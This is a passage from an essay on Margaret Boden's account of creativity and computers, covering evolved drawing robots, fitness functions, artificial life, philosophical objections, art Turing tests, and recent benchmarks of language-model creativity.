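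The first robots existed only in simulation. In *Fractal Drawings*, Bird and Stokes (2006) described a small wheeled robot with a pen and a sensor that could detect a line directly underneath it. A simple neural network connected the robot's sensors to its wheels and pen, and a genetic algorithm adjusted the strengths of the connections. The team bred 100 of these networks for 600 generations. They did not want to tell the robots what to draw, so they rewarded each robot for raising or lowering its pen soon after its line sensor changed state. The successful robots drew a line around the walls of the arena, then went round again making dashes beside it. When the team also rewarded the robots for covering more of the floor, the robots turned away from the walls and marked the middle.

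Bird and Stokes admitted that the patterns were "quite frankly, not particularly aesthetically interesting". The robots could see only a patch two millimetres square, had no way to judge a drawing and stopped only when they crashed or ran out of time. Bird and Stokes planned to give later robots a fractal detector and a preference for fractals, which are patterns that look similar at different magnifications. Such a robot could judge a drawing one patch at a time and would have a reason to stop once the pattern covered the floor.

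The team built a real robot, a ring about 33 centimetres across with a pen in the middle, which received its commands from a PC. In *The DrawBots*, Brown, Bigge and colleagues (2007) evolved its controller in a simulation where drawing was a way of finding food. The robot scored whenever its line crossed one of the food particles scattered on the floor, but it used up energy while the pen was down. The best robots drew sweeping curves that fanned out like the segments of an orange. In *Implicit Fitness Functions for Evolving a Drawing Robot*, Bird, Husbands and colleagues (2008) noted that the gaps between the curves were just wider than a food particle, so the robot wasted little energy crossing the same particle twice.

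On a real whiteboard the robot's wheels slipped, its curves came out closer together, and it tended to begin with a full circle. Small physical accidents like these were supposed to dilute Brown's signature, but Brown and colleagues treated them as a discrepancy they could correct by changing the simulation. The circuits that became radios had been tested in hardware in every generation, so evolution could exploit whatever was in the room. But the drawing robots evolved in simulation, and only the finished controllers went into the real machine, so by Bird and Layzell's own argument the robots could not have acquired a new sense.

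The team's engineering choices also had a large influence on the drawings, even if the results need not look like Brown's work. Bird and colleagues found that a network of 20 artificial neurons tended to draw loops, while one of 40 drew orange segments. With a more realistic model of the motors, the larger network drew circles and the smaller one drew spirals.

### The fitness function

Boden called the fitness function the project's "Achilles' heel" for two reasons. The psychological reason was that Brown might be unable to write a function free of his own taste, because people judge whether a drawing is coherent without being fully aware of how they do it.

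Brown had a better chance of keeping his own style out of the drawings if the robots' standards were simple and widely shared. Nearly everyone likes shiny things, for example, so a robot that evolved a preference for a silver pen would not be showing Brown's taste. Fractals might also have wide enough appeal. A physicist had claimed that most viewers respond well to the fractal patterns in Jackson Pollock's paintings, and a critic of the physicist's work found the same properties in a careless doodle of her own. Boden took this as a hint that a robot with a taste for fractals might make acceptable drawings that showed nobody's personal style. If the robots needed richer standards, Brown's style would probably reappear.

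Her philosophical reason applies even if Brown's signature disappears. The fitness function would still use standards that human beings naturally use, so the drawings would reflect his judgement, though as that of a "generic human being". Boden thought this would embarrass anyone who wanted to give the computer all the credit, even someone with no general objection to creative machines. If a physical accident gave the robots an entirely new style, it would last only if Brown, or a fitness function developed under his direction, favoured it. He might therefore count as the creative spirit behind drawings he did not foresee.

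If experts could still recognise the work as Brown's, Boden thought it would be "bizarre" to call the robot creative, because a personal signature is meant to show which person made something. Failing the test would therefore have counted heavily against the robots, but Brown would still have deserved some of the credit if they had passed.

Human artists also learn their standards from others, through teachers and museums, and nobody gives the teachers all the credit for a student's work. But a student can come to reject those standards, and the robots had no means of doing so. Boden mentioned that a fitness function can itself evolve, but something must then select among fitness functions, and the same question arises about whatever does the selecting.

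Bird and colleagues faced this problem in practice with their drawing robots. Putting artistic knowledge into the fitness function would probably improve the drawings, but it would make the robots less autonomous and so less useful for studying creativity. They thought audiences might be more interested in watching the robots draw than in seeing the finished drawings.

### Artificial life

Boden returned to evolving systems in her 2015 paper *Creativity and ALife*. ALife, or artificial life, is the field that studies life by building systems with lifelike properties. Some of its researchers want to achieve open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new adaptations. In *Routes to Open-Endedness in Evolutionary Systems*, Taylor (2018) distinguished three kinds of open-endedness and noted that they closely matched the three kinds of creativity in Boden's paper. His transformational kind introduces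 a new concept into the description of the system, as the first appearance of vision or winged flight did in biology.

Taylor thought the most impressive artificial examples were physical ones, and cited the evolved radio. Physical parts have many properties besides the one that evolution first selected. A bone that propped up the jaw in fish could also carry vibrations, and its descendant is now part of the mammalian ear. The parts of most virtual creatures have few properties that their programmers did not give them, so evolution has far fewer chances to find new uses for them. One remedy that Boden had discussed in 2015 was to let an evolving program draw on the internet, which contains much that its programmer did not put there. Other researchers have since tried to bring the two fields closer together. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024) observes that definitions of open-endedness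 very often mention creativity without explaining how the two differ.

Artificial life also offers a way to avoid a fitness function written by an artist. In Tierra, a virtual world from the early 1990s, the organisms are pieces of code that copy themselves, and those that do so successfully become more common without anyone having to judge them. But there is no reason to expect them to make anything people would want to look at, and Taylor considered Tierra's environment very impoverished.

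Some evolutionary artists have claimed that work like theirs may one day create real life inside a computer. Boden said they were mistaken, repeating an argument she had first made in 1999. Living things metabolize, which means they take in energy and use it to build and maintain their own bodies. Computers use energy and can even budget it, but they do not metabolize, and neither do creatures that exist only as programs.

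## Did Boden think a computer could really be creative, and what have researchers made of her view?

Boden was sure that computers are not alive, but she never gave a firm answer on whether they can really create. That was the last of four questions she asked in *The Creative Mind* and named after Ada Lovelace. Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions to originate anything". Boden's other three questions were whether computational ideas can help to explain human creativity, whether a computer could ever appear to be creative, and whether it could appear to recognise creativity.

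Boden answered yes to the question about human creativity and gave a guarded yes to both questions about appearances. Near the start of the book she said she would probably answer no to the last question, whether a computer could really be creative, but in the final chapter she was content to leave it undecided. By 2009 she was calling it "currently unanswerable", and she warned even her youngest readers not to expect a definitive answer in their lifetimes. She didn't think the lack of an answer mattered much for psychology, because a program that only appears creative can still show how a mind might work.

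### The objections and her replies

In her 2010 essay for the National Humanities Center, Boden listed the usual reasons for denying that computers can be creative: the programmer did the creative work; the machine is not conscious and has no desires or values, so it cannot judge what it makes; its symbols mean nothing to it; and art communicates human experience. She set all of these aside in the essay for the sake of argument. She answered the objection about the programmer by pointing to programs such as AARON that outdo their authors, and most of her other replies are in the last chapter of *The Creative Mind*.

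Some people think only brains are made of the right stuff for thinking. Boden agreed that this might be true but saw no evidence for it. Neuroscientists can explain how sodium helps a signal travel along a nerve cell, but nobody puzzled by intelligence, she remarked, ever exclaimed "Sodium – of course!" It is just as hard to see how brain tissue thinks as it is to see how silicon could.

The best-known argument about meaning is the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room. Searle imagined himself locked in a room with slips of paper covered in Chinese characters. An English rule book tells him which slips to hand out in return for the ones he receives. The people outside read his slips as sensible answers to their questions, although he understands no Chinese. Searle thought a computer running a program is in the same position. Putting the room inside a robot's head, with cameras for eyes,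 would not help, because he still wouldn't know what the characters meant.

Boden replied that Searle had drawn the wrong comparison. A program makes the computer do things, so its instructions are more than shapes on paper. The computer's relation to its program is closer to Searle's understanding of the English rule book than to his failure to understand the Chinese. She thought this gave programs "a toehold in semantics", but no more. The program BORIS, for example, answered questions about a story in which a man phones a lawyer friend after discovering his wife's infidelity. It had some grasp of what it is to compare two symbols, but none of what a telephone is, let alone jealousy.

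This toehold is too small to answer the objection as it applies to art. Someone who doubts that a program can write a poem about sleep doubts that it knows anything about sleep, and its ability to carry out instructions doesn't show that it does. Boden's better point was that understanding comes in degrees, so people should ask what a machine would have to be able to do to understand more.

In a 1994 commentary on the book, published alongside Bundy's, the AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord thought the Chinese Room threatened more than Boden admitted. He argued that if running a program produces no understanding, then writing programs is unlikely to explain how *Hamlet* came to be. The question she had set aside would then also undermine her psychological theory. But by Boden's account, Searle allowed that programs might explain what people do with meanings once they have them, which would cover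 much of what she wanted to know about how people combine and explore ideas.

Boden distinguished two meanings of "consciousness". The first is the ability to examine and judge one's own ideas. She thought creativity requires this because it involves recognising which ideas are valuable, but some programs could already do a little of it. Douglas Lenat's AM, for example, generated mathematical concepts, tested whether they were interesting and explored the ones that were. The second is felt experience, such as the feeling of a pinch on the arm. Boden saw no obvious reason why creativity should need this, and thought people understood it too poorly to prove that no computer could have it.

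Bringsjord thought creativity does need felt experience, at least in fiction. He argued that a novelist has to adopt the characters' points of view, and that only something with its own point of view can do so. He added that he had spent three years trying and failing to build a storytelling program with the methods Boden praised, but that failure is weak evidence about what computers can do in principle. His argument also depends heavily on what "adopt" means. An author has to work out what a jealous husband would notice and say, which is not obviously the same as feeling jealous.

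The objection about values led Matthew Elton, a researcher at Sussex, to look more closely at how creators exercise judgement. In *Towards Artificial Creativity*, Elton (1993) imagined historians discovering that Bach was tone-deaf. This Bach had run experiments on listeners, worked out a theory of what they liked, and composed by using dice to fill in the details. His music would be as good as ever, but Elton thought nobody would call him musically creative, because he had exercised no musical judgement. On this view, creativity depends on how someone produces a work as well as on the work's quality.

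Elton also thought a creator's standards have to change over time. A jazz program of the period picked notes at random from those its rules allowed, and would not have detected a repeated line. AM did better, because its ratings of what was interesting changed as it worked. AARON fell between the two, because it took account of what it had already drawn in a picture but started afresh with each new one. Crude methods of generating material need not be a problem if the judgement is good. The musician Brian Eno, for example, liked unreliable equipment and reckoned he made a hundred times as much music as he released.

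### Was she right to leave the question open?

Boden left the question undecided mainly for a moral reason. She argued that calling a computer really intelligent means accepting that it has interests. If a computer poet asked someone to check whether thrushes' eggs are blue, that person would then have some obligation to help. She mentioned an English magistrate who acquitted a man of cheating a car-park barrier, on the grounds that nobody can deceive a machine. She thought the facts about computers could not force people to admit them to the human community, and she suspected that people would more readily admit furry ones with attractive voices.

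This seems to me to treat two questions as one, whether something is creative and what we owe it, or at least it is not clear why they must go together. People can agree that a crow has found a creative way to reach its food without first deciding what they owe to crows. The claim that art is communication between humans raises a similar question about who belongs, but it applies to fewer kinds of creative work, since few people think that a proof or a drug molecule has to express its inventor's experience.

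Boden's definition of creativity also creates a tension, because it mentions novelty, surprise and value but not consciousness or membership of a community. Either the definition is complete, in which case AARON was already creative and the word "really" adds nothing, or it leaves out whatever "really" adds. Her best defence is that she defined creativity as an ability to come up with *ideas*, and it is disputed whether a program has any. She was justified in leaving open both that question and the question of felt experience. But people can already investigate whether a particular program meets Elton's demand, by looking at how it judges its work.

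### A Turing test for art

Boden was much more willing to say that computers could appear creative. Alan Turing had proposed testing a machine's intelligence by having someone question both it and a person and try to tell which was which. Boden (2010), in *The Turing test and artistic creativity*, adapted this to art. A program would pass if people couldn't tell its work from a human's, or if they saw as much aesthetic value in it, or both. She judged that AARON and Emmy had passed "in a relatively strong form". She thought Brown's starfish and the Edmonds piece that curators had shown with Rothko's paintings had passed too.

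In *On impact and evaluation in Computational Creativity* (2011), Pease and Colton objected that this was hardly a Turing test, because nobody questioned the program. They also thought the "or" made it too easy, since a work could pass by being good enough to exhibit, which confused creativity with cultural impact. The starfish was beautiful, but people had conceived, designed and evaluated it, and its software did nothing Pease and Colton would call imaginative.

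They also opposed testing whether people can tell a computer's work from a person's. Readers can often recognise a child's writing, but that doesn't make the child uncreative. Judges may also need to know who made a work. They cited a poetry reviewer who would find a certain poem about childbirth mediocre if a mother had written it but insightful if a man had. This kind of test also rewards pastiche, like a Photoshop filter that makes any photograph look Impressionist, and superficial tricks, like the slight wobble in AARON's lines.

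They suggested that a proper test would involve asking the program to draw something warm, to break the rules of Impressionism and work in the resulting style, or to explain why its best painting is good. No system in 2011 came close to passing. Current chatbots that make images will attempt all three, so these requests no longer separate programs from people as clearly. The same complaint about superficial tricks also applies to fluent explanations, unless the reasons given actually guided the picture.

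### How researchers judge creative programs

The usual definition of computational creativity matches the question that Boden thought she could answer. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* quotes a 2012 version by Colton and Wiggins, which describes the field as building systems whose behaviour "unbiased observers would deem to be creative". The word "unbiased" excludes people who refused to listen to Emmy once they knew what it was. But an observer who sees only the finished music would also call Elton's tone-deaf Bach creative, so the definition works better if observers can see the process too. Colton had separately proposed that software should show skill, imagination and an appreciation of what it is doing.

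Researchers have not agreed on how to measure any of this. Graeme Ritchie, one of the makers of the joke program JAPE, proposed criteria based on how typical a program's outputs are of their genre and how good they are, taking into account the examples that inspired the program. Pease and Colton instead described what a program contributes, which may be a picture, the concept behind it, a standard for judging it, an explanation of it, or a new method for producing any of these. On this view, a program that devises its own aesthetic standard does more than one that applies its programmer's. Boden saw this reliance on the programmer's standard as a difficulty with fitness functions.

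They measured impact separately. Each member of an imagined audience rates how a work affected their well-being, from −1 to 1. Popularity is the average rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and divisiveness is the average distance of the ratings from their mean. A work that half the audience rates 1 and half rates −1 has the same popularity, 0.5, as a work that everyone rates 0, but its divisiveness is 1 instead of 0. Neither score shows whether the program deserves the credit.

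### Is combination still the hardest kind?

In 2009 Boden judged that combinational creativity was the hardest of her three kinds for AI, and the joke-generating program JAPE shows why. One of its riddles asks what you call a depressed train, and the answer is "a low-comotive". The program has to connect "depressed" with "low", know that a locomotive is a train, and match the sound of "low" to the start of "locomotive". JAPE had templates for nine types of joke and a network linking over 30,000 items by meaning, sound, spelling, syllables and grammar. Boden thought its jokes were good enough for a Christmas cracker.

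Boden thought it would take forever to give a computer the knowledge that a Jane Austen joke requires. In *The Creative Mind* she doubted that a program could even mimic a schoolgirl's letter to her best friend. Language models now write such letters on request. She was right that nobody would enter a lifetime's knowledge by hand, but models acquire a great deal of it by training on text.

Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*, tested this kind of creativity directly. Their study now covers 35 models, including GPT-6 Astra, and 75 people. They picked pairs of unrelated things and set three tasks:

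- **Association:** connect the pair by a chain of true statements. One model got from radio to the Milky Way through a hit song about Van Gogh, who painted *The Starry Night*.
- **Analogy:** find matching relations and use them to invent something. Given a blue whale and a mattress, a model matched barnacles to dust mites and turned the vacuum cleaner into a drone that grooms whales.
- **Blending:** find an abstract description that fits both things, then merge them into a new concept.

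| Task | Valid answers, models | Valid answers, people |
|---|---|---|
| Association | 59.0% | 22.1% |
| Analogy | 53.4% | 32.9% |
| Blending | 43.4% | 12.8% |

The gap is large, but the comparison favours the models somewhat. The people were online recruits, not poets, and scored zero for any item they skipped. Language models also judged the answers. On analogies and blends, they agreed with human judges 75% of the time when the panel was unanimous. The association task rewards wide factual knowledge, which gives models an obvious advantage, although Boden said programs lacked this knowledge.

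In the blending task, the models had the most trouble finding the shared description. For photosynthesis and bread, only one of the leading models found a description that fitted both. Once models had a valid description, they produced a coherent concept 97% of the time. About one in five of the models' inventions also shared at least two properties with another model's invention for the same pair, and for blends it was more than one in three. Each model's idea might still be P-creative, but if several models have the same idea, at most one can be H-creative.

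Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared combination with exploration in *CreativeBench*, which the work above does not do, using 1,859 programming problems. The combinational problems required code that joined different domains, such as data processing and graph algorithms. For the exploratory ones, a model solved a problem, then a new rule banned the method it had used, and this was repeated until the model could find no further solution. The score multiplied correctness by novelty, measured as distance from the source programs or from the unrestricted solution, so an answer had to be both correct and novel to score well.

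Larger models did much better than smaller ones at combination but only slightly better at exploration. Their code was correct more often but no more novel. Letting a model reason at length before answering helped with exploration but made almost no difference to combination. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite solved 36% of the combinational problems and 24% of the exploratory ones, though the two sets may differ in difficulty. Joining two pieces of code is a much narrower task than comparing sleep to knitting, because the code only has to run and do something different, while the comparison has to strike a reader as apt.

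So Boden's ranking described the programs of 2009 well but no longer seems to hold. Her explanation for it, that combination depends on a large store of knowledge, has lasted better. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs? (2026)* found that models' scores on Schapiro and colleagues' tasks had a correlation of 0.61 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Scores on a benchmark of scientific ideas had a correlation of only 0.18 with MMLU-Pro. This is roughly what one would expect if her explanation is right.

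Transformation is harder to test, and *CreativeBench* leaves it out. *Universe of Thoughts* turns all three kinds of creativity into instructions for a language model, such as borrowing structure from other sources or changing the rules. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation (2025)* similarly sorts existing methods by the kind each is expected to produce. But a model told to break a rule may not produce anything worthwhile, so these labels describe only what the methods attempt.

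*Disclosure and dissolution (2026)* argues that Boden's framework of three kinds of creativity has become outdated, partly because AI produces so much so quickly, and that academics use it to dismiss AI as "sophisticated search". Some may do so, but Boden's views don't support that conclusion. She thought exploration accounted for most of what Mozart did, and she was willing to call AARON H-creative for its use of colour.

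### A mathematical proof from 2026

Boden died before the AI results of 2026, so applying her terms to them does not show what she would have said. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also exists in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

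The proof is new, and it is valuable because it implies two other central conjectures in the same area of mathematics. Surprise depends on the audience, but a solution to a problem that specialists had been unable to solve for 35 years probably counts as surprising. The result is H-creative by Boden's definition, at least if we accept that a model can have ideas.

It is less clear which kind of creativity the proof shows. The Lean version shows that the proof follows from accepted axioms, but by that standard every correct proof would be exploratory, including those that changed how mathematicians work. Bundy noticed this problem in 1994 and pointed out that mathematicians often value a new proof method more than the new proof itself. It is more useful to treat the methods that specialists already use as the conceptual space. If the proof joins methods from separate areas, it is combinational,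 and if it takes a familiar method further, it is exploratory. If it drops an assumption that had shaped everyone's earlier attempts, it is arguably transformational. Lean cannot show which kind it is, because it checks only whether the steps are valid, not how they differ from what people had tried.

Boden also criticized BACON, an older family of programs that rediscovered Boyle's law, Ohm's law and Kepler's third law from experimental data. She said the programs were "spoon-fed with the relevant questions". Their makers had told them to look for mathematical patterns, whereas Galileo and his successors had first had to ask whether nature contained such patterns at all. OpenAI's models also answered a question that people had posed, but so does any mathematician who proves someone else's conjecture. Boden's criticism is therefore a reason not to credit the models with the question, but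 it doesn't diminish the proof.
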